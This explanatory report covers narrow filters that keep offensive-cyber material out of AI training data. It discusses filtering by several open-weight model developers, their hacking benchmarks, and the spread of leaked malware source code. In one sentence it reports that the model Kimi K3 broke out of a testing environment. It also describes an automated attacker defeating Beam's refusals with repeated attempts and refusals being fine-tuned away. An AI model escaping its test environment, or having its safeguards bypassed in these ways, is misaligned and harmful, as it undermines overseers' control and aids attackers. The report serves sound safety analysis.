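# Narrow Filters for Cyberattack Material in AI Training Data

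## What would a narrow cyber filter remove, and why not remove everything about attacks?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing called the pretraining corpus. Developers assemble the corpus mainly from public web pages and code repositories, the sites where programmers store and share source code, and add books, papers and licensed collections. They measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The corpus for Beam, a model the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026, contained 23.8 trillion tokens selected from web, public and licensed data, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026).

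AI training data contains a good deal of material about breaking into computers, including university lectures, public databases of software flaws, and hobbyists' accounts of solving security puzzles. It also contains much smaller amounts of leaked source code for criminal software, working attack programs, and manuals that gangs wrote for their members. A cyber filter removes some of this material before training begins. A broad filter removes all offensive security content, while a narrow filter removes only the categories that help attackers a great deal and defenders little.

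### How a filter works, and why a developer might want one

Filters usually run in steps, starting with the one that takes the least compute. A simple rule, such as a list of suspicious words, flags candidates from all the documents. A classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples, then scores each candidate, and the developer deletes those above a chosen threshold. University of Oxford (2025) describes a pipeline of this kind for dangerous biological knowledge, in which keyword blocklists and a classifier together removed about 8–9% of the dataset. On a corpus as long as Beam's, 8% would be 1.9 trillion tokens.

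A classifier that cleans training data can be slow and thorough because no user is waiting for an answer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on openness in AI, suggests a small classifier for a live service and a larger one for offline cleaning. It lists child sexual abuse material, personal data and copyrighted text as examples of what developers can remove from fine-tuning data this way. Beam's pretraining included a filter for harmful content and personal data, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

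The alternative is to leave the corpus alone and train the model to decline certain requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards of this kind for requests that would lower the barriers to developing cyber weapons. Refusal training changes what the model does with its knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. This is the main argument for filtering in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Refusal training may be good enough when the model runs on a company's own servers, because the company can watch the traffic and close accounts.

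Developers can, by contrast, download open-weight models and run them on their own hardware, as Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) explains. They can also fine-tune these models, which means continuing their training on data of their choice, and O'Brien points out that bad actors can easily remove refusals that way. The company cannot recall the copies. Some open-weight models are large. Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) reports that Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, became available one day after Meta released an open model with 816 billion.

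If a model was never trained on the material, the protection doesn't depend on refusals that a user could get around. O'Brien expects even a fully jailbroken model, one that no longer refuses anything, to be of little help if it lacks enough of the knowledge. The user can still try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, so the protection depends on how much work that takes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, write that fine-tuning rapidly undoes unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a finished model, whereas filtering the training data gives more resistance. They name cyber misuse among their concerns, but their experiments used medical text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* deals with biological risk, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone who proposes a cyber filter is therefore extrapolating from other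 subjects.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises an objection of principle, that a method for removing unwanted content is also a method for suppressing information, whoever decides what is unwanted. It adds that someone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The objection is stronger against a filter that removes a whole field of study than against a short list of targets that outsiders could inspect. It still applies to the short list, because outsiders can inspect it only if the developer publishes it.

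### A flaw found, fixed and attacked

Suppose a company sells booking software to dental clinics. The program reserves enough memory for a patient's name of up to 100 characters, then copies in whatever the web form sends without checking the length. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and nobody notices it for six years.

Then a researcher submits a name of 5,000 characters and the program crashes. She works out that the extra characters overwrote neighbouring memory, and that a more skilled, malicious sender might take control of the program. She reports the flaw to the company privately and includes a proof of concept, which shows that it is real but leaves out the parts an actual attack would need. The company writes a patch, a corrected version of the faulty code, and publishes it with a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability.

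From that day the clinics know what to fix, but criminals also know where to look for the flaw. Half of the clinics install the patch within a week, and the others take two months. The time between the public release of a fix and its installation on most affected systems is called the patch gap. During the gap, a criminal writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get into a system. He uses it to install malware, software written to do harm. In this case the malware is ransomware, which encrypts the clinic's files so that the gang can demand money for the key.

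Nearly every step produces text. The researcher publishes her discovery, a database lists the CVE, the patch is stored in a code repository, and a security firm describes the attack for other defenders. If the gang later quarrels, a member may leak the ransomware's source code and instructions. All of this can end up in the same corpus.

### The proposal to remove all of it

In *On excluding dangerous information from training*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 17 November 2023, ShayBenMoshe proposed that developers exclude nearly everything on that list. ShayBenMoshe had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics and had a background in software engineering and cybersecurity research.

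The post names the following for exclusion:

- specific vulnerabilities and exploits, with "all CVEs" as the example;
- explanations of whole classes of vulnerability, such as the memory error in the booking program;
- the protections that operating systems and compilers put in an exploit's way;
- the techniques by which exploits get past them;
- the tools of the trade, from attack toolkits to antivirus capabilities and fuzzers.

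A fuzzer is a program that feeds large amounts of malformed input to other software to see what makes it crash. The researcher in the example could have used one, and so could the company before it sold anything. ShayBenMoshe considered two other items more debatable: the source code of exposed components, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic, and the technical details of real incidents.

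The case for the filter rested on a few claims. Offensive security content is "fairly narrow and self-contained", so a model trained without it should be about as capable elsewhere. All of the listed material seems easy to detect with a classifier built from a small language model. The filter need not catch everything, since models at the time had to see many examples of something to learn it. Professionals with a real need, such as penetration testers (people whom organisations pay to attack their systems), could train specialised models. A criminal would have to train an advanced model from scratch or obtain a model's weights and fine-tune them, and both take skill, money and time. That last claim is weaker for open-weight models, because the criminal gets the weights free and only has to fine-tune them.

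A commenter answered that a model without cybersecurity knowledge will write insecure code. Much of that code will face the internet without review by anyone who knows security, and criminals will exploit some of its flaws to add computers to botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. At best the model would recognise its own ignorance and warn the user, but the commenter doubted that users in a hurry would listen. The commenter thought that leaving all code out of the training data would at least avoid this, since the model would not appear to solve one problem while creating another.

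ShayBenMoshe replied that secure programming and attacking draw on different knowledge. Programmers should know the common kinds of mistake and how to avoid them, so that information should probably stay in the training data, at least for models that complete code. The rest is irrelevant to programmers. Compilers and operating systems apply protections automatically, ordinary development doesn't use exploit techniques, and a list of the past few years' vulnerabilities doesn't make new code safer but does help people attack unpatched systems. ShayBenMoshe also wondered whether examples of unsafe code might teach a model to write more of it, and later suggested Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark as a way to examine this, but neither side ran the test.

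The reply is good as far as it goes, but it gives up part of the original list. The post proposed removing classes of vulnerability, and the common mistakes that the reply would keep are largely the same thing. The reply also treats the protections too quickly, since somebody has to write the compiler and the operating system. The commenter's worry has a factual basis. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that code models frequently output insecure code under experimental conditions. A broad filter would be applied to models that already have this problem.

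Both sides wrote as though programmers were the only defenders. Security analysts also need to know what attackers do, and Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that knowledge of adversarial tactics helps people find and remove vulnerabilities before anyone uses them. The way developers choose training data for defenders' models is even better evidence. For the corpus described in *MiST* (2026), a paper on training language models for cybersecurity, they kept blog posts with concrete descriptions of threats, attacker behaviour and real incidents, and dropped high-level or purely defensive commentary. A broad filter would delete much of the material they kept.

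Recent work also casts doubt on the claim that the material is easy to detect. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model specialised in security, describes a search of training data with 795 security keywords. Words such as "policy", "secure" and "sandbox" matched so many irrelevant texts that the report lists them as a problem, along with abbreviations such as "DOS". *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) separates practical offensive text from conceptual or defensive discussion, but its keywords for the practical side include basic processor instructions such as "call", "test" and "push", which also appear in any manual on low-level programming. The researchers had to add harmless security text to the material their model should retain, because such text resembles the hazardous kind. In their work on biology, general encyclopedia text had been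 enough.

### What the narrow filter would take instead

The narrow proposal would remove finished attack tools, operating instructions, and one kind of secret. It addresses the commenter's objection by keeping the material programmers learn from, which includes textbooks, CVE entries, explanations of common mistakes, documentation of fuzzers and protections, and published patches.

| Target | What it consists of | Related material that stays |
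|---|---|---|
| Leaked malware and builders | Source code of criminal software, and builders, the programs that produce customised copies of it | News and technical analysis of the leak |
| Government hacking tools | Intrusion tools that state agencies developed and lost control of | Advisories on the flaws involved |
| Industrial attack code | Programs made to disrupt equipment in power grids, factories and the like | Engineering manuals, incident reports |
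| Pirated intrusion frameworks | Unlicensed copies of command-and-control frameworks, software that directs compromised computers remotely | Advice on how to detect them |
| Weaponized exploit chains | Several exploits joined and made reliable enough to take over a target in practice | Most proofs of concept |
| Undisclosed flaws | Details of vulnerabilities that are not yet public | Flaws with a CVE and a patch |
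| Criminal playbooks | Manuals that a gang gives its members for carrying out intrusions | Threat-intelligence reports, the analyses written for defenders |

Undisclosed flaws fit least well in the table because they should not be on the web at all, but they can get into training data another way. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several software projects, raised this problem on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Maintainers had begun using AI services to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before disclosure. Stanley understood that the operators of these services add conversations to their training data, and presumed that other users might then find the same information sooner.

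For other entries in the table, the difficulty is deciding which column they belong in. Cisco (2025) acknowledges, in a framework for classifying AI risks, that the line between education and enablement "can be subtle" in cybersecurity. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) tries to draw this line by separating requests for executable weapons from requests for security knowledge in a set of 1,554 prompts with consensus labels. A web page can be harder to classify than a prompt, which is short and has one purpose, because the page may alternate paragraphs of a gang's manual with a researcher's commentary on them.

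A narrow filter can remove finished exploits, but it leaves in knowledge that a model might use to work them out. Li, Tang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that models may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into unsafe behaviour. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, makes a similar point about weapons instructions that a model might piece together from ordinary scientific literature. In the same way, a model trained on textbooks, CVE entries and patches might work out an exploit that none of its training documents contained. A broad filter handles this risk better, at least on paper, because it removes the underlying material too.

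### Three tests for a target

Whether any row of the table deserves a filter depends on three measures.

Identifiability is the degree to which a filter can find the target and leave its neighbours alone. It has two components. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the target, and recall is the share of the target that gets flagged. If *TP* is the number of target documents that the filter flags, *FP* the number of other documents that it flags by mistake, and *FN* the number of target documents that it misses, then

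precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is hard to achieve when the target is rare. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a corpus of one billion belong to the target, and that a classifier catches 95% of them (its recall) but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It flags 9,500 documents correctly and about a million by mistake, so its precision is below 1%. The mistakes are only 0.1% of the corpus, but they will probably be concentrated in security writing, which most resembles the target, so the developer will have unintentionally built a fairly broad filter.

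Added hazard is how much more an attacker could do with a model trained on the material than with the same model trained without it. The comparison counts everything else within the attacker's reach in both cases, such as the other documents in the corpus and any downloadable copy of the material. A frightening document can therefore have low added hazard if the attacker could get the same help from those other sources.

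Defensive loss is the work that programmers, testers and analysts could do with the unfiltered model but not with the filtered one. The loss is smaller if they can get the same help another way. For example, the Center for AI Safety suggests giving approved users access to an unrestricted model.

A classifier could learn to recognise textbook chapters on memory errors, the kind of flaw in the booking program. But the same topic appears in programming courses, compiler manuals and bug reports, so a filter aimed at the dangerous part would have poor precision. One chapter adds almost no hazard, because hundreds of other texts cover the same ground. Removing all of them might well make a model worse at attacks, but it would also make the model worse at noticing that a program copies a name without checking its length. The loss to defence would be very large and would affect everyone who uses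 software.

A filter for a leaked ransomware builder would look for its source code, settings files and instructions, since compiled programs seldom end up in a text corpus. Exact copies of a known leak are easy to match, but altered fragments are harder, and the filter has to spare the many articles that discuss the leak. It is doubtful that training on the builder adds much hazard, because a criminal who has found it can run it without a model. The training data matters only if it makes the model better at rewriting or repairing such code than ordinary programming text already would. Malware analysts would lose something from the filter, since a model that had seen the code might recognise related malware sooner, though an analyst with a sample can show it to the model directly. The programmers the commenter had in mind would lose practically nothing, because a ransomware builder teaches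 little about ordinary tasks such as writing a booking form.

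## What have developers removed from training data so far?

In late 2026, three developers of open-weight models reported that they had kept some material about cyberattacks out of training. Reflection did this for Beam. The Straits Times reported that two Chinese companies had also done it, Moonshot AI for Kimi K3.1 Pro (*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*) and Tencent for Hy4 (*Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*). The three developers removed different material, and only Moonshot reported a score for a version without the filter.

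Two of the stages in the table below come after pretraining. Mid-training continues the same kind of learning on a smaller, selected dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in simulated environments, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

| Model | Material removed | Stage | Hacking test | Unfiltered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
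| Beam | Exploit collections, malware source code, operational tradecraft | Unclear | 50 challenges, and an external evaluation | No comparison in the cyber results |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber-related data and vulnerability-research tasks | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | 81.0% on an internal benchmark | 90.5% on the same benchmark |
| Hy4 | Exploit development, reverse engineering, penetration testing | Unclear | No reported result | No reported comparison |

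### Beam's excluded categories

Reflection describes its cyber filter in one sentence, in the part of its technical report on offensive cyber capability. It writes that it curates training data to exclude "operational offensive-cyber content", such as collections of exploits, malware source code, and operational tradecraft (the practical methods intruders use to get into a network and stay there unnoticed). The same sentence mentions training the model to refuse cyber requests.

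Reflection's removals from Beam's training data are closer to a narrow filter than Moonshot's or Tencent's. Leaked malware source code is one of the narrow targets, and gang manuals consist largely of tradecraft. It is less clear whether Beam also lost texts that a narrow filter would keep. These include most of the proofs of concept in public exploit collections, and threat-intelligence reports, which describe intruders' methods in detail because defenders need to recognise them. Reflection's description of the removals doesn't give the definitions that would settle this, a count of removed documents, or error rates.

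The report's account of pretraining makes the claim harder to interpret. Reflection lists the removal of duplicate text, personal data and sexual content, but not cyber material. It adds that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Yet Reflection includes "targeted pretraining filtering" among the reasons for Beam's results in the conclusion of the safety chapter.

Reflection may have excluded the material through its choice of sources, since a developer can leave out a repository known for its malware collection without building a detector. Or the exclusion may apply mainly to later stages, where Reflection assembled data on science, competitive programming, software engineering and the use of command-line terminals. Either explanation would fit both passages. In both cases, copies of leaked malware on ordinary web pages could have stayed in the pretraining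 corpus, because no step on Reflection's list would have targeted them. Deduplication would have removed repeated copies of the same leak but kept one.

So a narrow filter may cover only part of Beam's data. An outsider can't tell from the report whether a particular leak is in the model.

### What Beam could still do

Reflection tested Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI systems. In each, the model had to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Beam worked without human help, could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and had to give the exact flag to succeed. Forty of the challenges tested individual skills, and the other ten came from CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks with several stages. Irregular keeps the challenges private, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions.

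Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the single expert challenge. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges among the models tested. No model solved more than six of those, so Beam's total must be in the low or middle twenties, compared with 31 for the two strongest models. According to Reflection, Beam did better than all the Western open models in the comparison and worse than the leading open models.

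Oddly, Beam did well on the hard challenges but solved only 9 of the 14 easy ones, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. Reflection describes Beam as reliable on routine exploitation, which overstates this result. A filter that removed ordinary exploit code might produce this pattern. So might refusal training, if the easiest challenges look most like plain requests to attack something. The sample is also small, and Reflection ran the tests with Mirror, its own software for operating the model, which it had not tuned for security work.

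A second Beam, trained the same way on unfiltered data, would help to separate these explanations, but the cyber results include no such model. They compare Beam with other companies' models, which differ from it in size, data and much else. Chen and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models in their work on weapons material. Doing the same for Beam would have meant repeating a pretraining run that took 21.9 days on 6,144 graphics processors, though comparing smaller filtered and unfiltered models would also have been informative.

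Irregular also evaluated Beam. Its average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60%, depending on the category, and it completed no CyScenarioBench scenario from start to finish. Irregular concluded that Beam could give limited help to skilled operators on narrow tasks. Beam's failure to complete any scenario is weak evidence that the filter worked. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, so Beam would probably have scored 0% without filtering.

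Another test suggests that a good deal of operational knowledge survived. Gray Swan, which tests AI models by attacking their safeguards, ran an automated attacker against Beam on 100 cyber scenarios, 54 of them malicious and 46 useful to both attackers and defenders, with up to 200 attempts at each. Single attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts succeeded in most scenarios in cyber and several other areas. Gray Swan graded the answers on such things as working code, commands and details of the target. A general answer could hardly pass, so Beam must have had usable knowledge in the scenarios where the attacker succeeded. The graders did not try the answers against real systems, so the test can't establish how much they would help a criminal.

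Reflection rates Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models. This resembles the test of added hazard because it accounts for what an attacker could already download. But it compares Beam with other models, not with an unfiltered Beam, so the rating doesn't show how much effect the filter had.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. It described the model as in the three-trillion-parameter class, about six times the size of Beam. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found and removed cyber-related content and vulnerability-research tasks from both its mid-training data and its reinforcement-learning environments, while keeping general coding material.

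Neither report mentions a filter on the pretraining corpus, where most leaked malware and criminal manuals would be. The reports describe the removed material only in general terms, as cyber-related, so it may have included defensive writing. Unlike a narrow pretraining filter, Moonshot's filter apparently covered a broad subject and applied only to the later stages of training.

Filtering is easier at those stages because attack material makes up a larger share of the data. If a mid-training set has 10 million documents and 100,000 of them concern attacks, the classifier from the earlier example would flag 95,000 documents correctly and 9,900 by mistake. Its precision would be about 91%, compared with below 1% on a whole corpus. With reinforcement-learning environments, the developer may not need a classifier. Somebody built or bought each set of tasks for a purpose, so the developer can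 leave out a set that trains the model to exploit software.

Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that it had trained without these measures. On an internal benchmark of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. K3.1 Pro's score was about a tenth lower, but its failure rate was twice as high, at 19.0% compared with 9.5%.

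How much that would hinder an attacker depends on the work. Suppose an intrusion needs five steps, each as hard as a typical benchmark task, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The unfiltered model would complete all five about 61% of the time (0.905⁵), and the filtered one about 35% of the time (0.81⁵). But an attacker can often try again. If failures were random from one run to the next, two runs of the filtered model would solve about 96% of the tasks (1 − 0.19²), more than the unfiltered model solves in one. If the model fails on the same tasks every time, repeating them gains nothing. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

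The benchmark also measured the ability to find vulnerabilities, which defenders need in order to fix them. Moonshot itself argued that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old, neglected systems. Some of the 9.5 points may therefore reflect lost defensive ability. A separate score for finding vulnerabilities without exploiting them would show how much.

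Moonshot's result shows that removing cyber data from the later stages of training can measurably lower a score without eliminating the skill. General coding ability may account for much of what remained. Because Moonshot removed text and practice tasks together, the result doesn't show which removal mattered, and a model might lose more from missing the practice than the text. It also doesn't show what a narrow pretraining filter would achieve.

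Moonshot acknowledged that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides an independent baseline for Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July. In this joint test, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and asked it to develop exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open model. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

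They also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and a deliberately planted route through it. Moonshot scored the filtered K3.1 Pro above K3, which could sometimes carry out this kind of attack by itself. The filter seems to have cancelled part of the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro. This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of avoiding the release of weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

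The institutes' report also helps explain why Moonshot would want more than refusals, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development during the tests. In Reflection's evaluation of conversations, Kimi K3 refused or redirected 67.0% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 88.9% for Beam.

Nobody had independently verified Moonshot's scores when The Straits Times reported them, and no outside test of K3.1 Pro seems to have followed. With the weights, outsiders could repeat the institutes' tests on the filtered model, but they could measure the filter's effect only if Moonshot also gave them the unfiltered version, which it didn't want to release.

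### Why Hy4's filter is broad

Tencent released Hy4 as an open model on 4 November 2026. The company said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content and filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. These are whole fields, and defenders work in all three.

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does when only its compiled form is available. Suppose the ransomware gang from the earlier example attacks the dental clinics, and an analyst recovers the malicious program from one of their computers. Without the source code, she has to read the processor instructions to find out which files the program encrypts, how it spreads, and whether a mistake in the encryption would let the clinics recover their records without paying the ransom. She also needs this work to write a signature, a pattern that security tools use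 to recognise the same malware elsewhere. A model trained without reverse-engineering text would probably be worse at helping her, though it might still learn some of the skill from ordinary writing on low-level programming.

The other categories have similar problems. A penetration tester could have found the booking program's flaw before any criminal did. A defender who knows how people develop exploits can judge whether a newly announced flaw needs fixing tonight or next month.

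The word "defensive" doesn't help much in deciding what to keep. Tencent's description suggests that it preferred the kind of commentary that the developers of the MiST security corpus threw away. A threat-intelligence report on the clinics' ransomware might contain ten pages of reverse engineering and a page of advice. If Tencent's classifier classified whole documents, it would have had to keep or remove all eleven pages.

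Hy4's filter does poorly on defensive loss and is hard to judge on the other two tests. Penetration testing has its own vocabulary, so clear examples should be easy to find. Reverse engineering will be harder to separate from material on compilers and debugging. The added hazard is unknown because Tencent doesn't seem to have published a hacking score for Hy4, with or without the excluded data.

Channel Insider's *Tencent Hy4 Challenges Chinese AI Rivals With 770B Parameters* describes an internal blind test in which 163 Tencent experts compared models on 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 scored 2.99 out of 4, slightly ahead of Kimi K3 with 2.94 and GLM-5.3 with 2.92. This would be mildly reassuring about whether a broad filter makes a model less useful to programmers. But the test appears to have used a version of Hy4 that Tencent made public before the November release, and that version may not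 have had the same filter.

### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, about a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls on some AI technology. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware or automatically alters it, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times, the draft's reasons include the risk to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

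Ding and Anderson, two journalists who reported on the Chinese models in November, attribute the proposal to the Ministry of Commerce. They add that large language models deemed "world-leading" could face restrictions on deployment abroad. The measures were open for public comment in October and were still a proposal when Ding and Anderson wrote.

Their article presents the reduced cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as following the proposal, but the proposal is a doubtful explanation for K3.1 Pro. Reinforcement learning for Beam took four weeks. If Moonshot's took about as long, the company must have chosen its training environments before the draft appeared. It could have heard about the plans in advance, and there were other reasons to act. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 had broken out of a testing environment run by the UK institute. They also report that, according to the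 security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries.

Chinese developers have also responded in ways other than filtering. Alibaba announced the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights, so outside defenders can't run the model on their own machines. Before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. These warnings leave the model unchanged but give defenders a head start, which helps only if they install the fixes in time. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method can completely eliminate the risk.

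If the ministry adopts the draft, developers of open-weight models will have a stronger reason to filter, since anyone abroad can download published weights. But the controls, as reported, apply to what the technology can do, regardless of what its developer removed from the training data. A filtered model that still scores 81% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities might count as a discovery tool. The draft treats malware generation more harshly, which is closer to the reasoning behind a narrow filter, because defenders constantly search for vulnerabilities but seldom need to produce new malware.

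## What followed when criminal malware source code leaked?

Reflection listed malware source code among the material it kept out of Beam's training data. Criminals usually keep such code private, because anyone who has it can make the malware without paying them. Since 2011 several gangs have lost control of their code, and a few have published it on purpose. Security companies then counted the derivative families, meaning malware that other people built from the code, and these counts give a rough idea of how much harm the published files did. The harm a model trained on those files would add has to be estimated indirectly.

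### Zeus and the trade in its code

The Zeus malware stole money from online bank accounts. Its author sold it as a kit, with support for buyers. In October 2010 he handed it over to the maker of a competing kit, who offered existing customers a 30% discount, according to Krebs on Security's *SpyEye v ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010).

By March 2011 the Zeus source code was on sale on at least two criminal forums, where the Danish company CSIS noticed it. In May CSIS found complete copies circulating for free. The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011) reports that CSIS compiled the code, turning it into a program that a computer can run, and that the program worked. Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) predicted that criminals would modify the code and spread the threat further.

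Within months of the leak, criminals were using Zeus code in other malware. In August, they were selling a kit called Ice IX, built on Zeus, for $1,800, according to eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild*. Someone had also added parts of Zeus to Ramnit, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that was already very common. Ice IX's developer probably got the code some other way, because he had shown a first version to other criminals in late April, before the free copies appeared, according to *New Trojan Ice IX Written Over Zeus’ Ruins* (2011), a post from the security company RSA.

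Sophos' *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer Gameover ZeuS* attributes two new kits, Ice IX and Citadel, to the ZeuS leak. ThreatDown's *The life and death of the ZeuS Trojan* names six variants, including GameOver, which Sophos places in a line of private versions that were never sold. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, date the first private builds to September 2010, before the leak. Neither Sophos' list nor ThreatDown's is a systematic count.

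### Mirai

Mirai took over routers, cameras and other devices that still had factory passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. It surfaced on 1 August 2016, and its author published the source code on 30 September. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracks it from August 2016 to the end of February 2017.

Before Mirai's source code was released, 24 different Mirai programs had turned up in a shared collection of suspicious files. The researchers gathered 1,028 over the whole study. They found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. This suggests that many people were running their own copies, though they could not tie each group to a separate operator.

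Three weeks after the release, one of these groups attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. That group's copies of Mirai showed no changes over time, yet by one measure of size it was the largest of the 33 groups. Another group, which kept adding passwords for its copies to try, ranked 19th. Infections peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November, two or three times the September level, after a different group added an exploit for home routers.

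Much of the damage therefore needed little skill, but the peak needed someone who could extend the program. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) lists four leaks of botnet source code before Mirai's, including Bashlite's in 2014. Mirai had a longer password list than Bashlite and found devices much faster. Publishing a better program apparently made a difference even though criminals already had a worse one for free.

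### Babuk, Conti and the LockBit builder

Babuk was ransomware with versions for Windows, storage devices and ESXi, a product that lets one physical server run many virtual machines. An attacker who encrypts an ESXi server locks all its virtual machines at once. A Babuk developer leaked the code in September 2021. Few derivatives appeared at first, but in May 2022 Trend Micro's *New Linux Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targets EXSi Devices* described one that criminals had already used in several attacks.

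The best count is in *Hypervisor Ransomware*, by SentinelLabs, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. It identifies 10 ransomware families whose ESXi versions, which emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023, are based on Babuk's code. The researchers searched malware samples for an oddly worded message that occurs in the source code. They then compiled Babuk themselves, keeping the function names that criminals normally strip out. They compared the result with each candidate by looking at how the programs searched for files, read their instructions and encrypted data.

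The comparison also ruled out some candidates, including ESXiArgs, which hit many servers in February 2023. Other reports had traced it to Babuk, but SentinelOne found that the two shared little beyond an open-source encryption component that anyone could use. The links to two well-known gangs are harder to interpret. A sample associated with REvil resembled Babuk, but REvil was already using an ESXi version by June 2021, before the leak. SentinelOne suggests that the gangs may have hired the same developer, which would explain part of the similarity without the leak.

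Conti, the other gang, struggled to get its ESXi program to work, according to its leaked chats. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after Babuk's code came out, so even an experienced gang may have needed the leak to finish its program. Conti's own source code leaked early in 2022, after the gang publicly supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine. SentinelOne used the Windows part of that code for comparison but did not count the families built on it, so the Conti leak is of little use for estimating harm.

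In September 2022 two people published slightly different copies of the builder for LockBit 3.0, then among the most common ransomware. The builder contains finished templates, so the user chooses settings and gets a customised encryptor with a matching decryptor. This takes less work than starting from source code, which the user has to compile with programming tools, fixing whatever goes wrong. Babuk's leak also included a builder, but as source code that users first had to compile.

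This probably explains why people reused LockBit's builder so much sooner. Immediately after the leak, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, dealt with an intrusion in which the attacker used LockBit's program under the name of a previously unknown group. Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* analysed 396 samples, and Paganini's *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* (2023) reports that 312 of them came from the leaked builder. The ransom notes in 77 samples didn't mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders made those samples. Many samples kept the builder's default settings, which Kaspersky attributes to urgency or laziness. According to SC Media, Bl00dy, GetLucky and the gang behind Buhti all used the builder.

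### Code that its makers published

The makers of VanHelsing, a ransomware service launched in March 2025, published part of their own code that May to spoil a former developer's attempt to sell the code. The service then had eight known victims, according to BleepingComputer's *VanHelsing ransomware builder leaked on hacking forum* (2025). Veeam's *Dangerous Tools in Clumsy Hands* gives the asking price as $10,000 and notes that the published files lacked the Linux builder, which limited their immediate value. In January 2026, Brandefense claimed "multiple forks" (separately developed versions) but gave no number.

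A larger release came a year later with the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm. The worm steals programmers' credentials for publishing software packages, then uses them to publish infected versions, mainly on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared code. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that a new wave began on 11 May 2026 and that the source code appeared the next day. The group responsible, TeamPCP, included instructions and promised money to people who used the worm, according to SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm's Source Code*. Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026) interprets the release as cover, since investigators find it harder to identify the original group once others use the same code.

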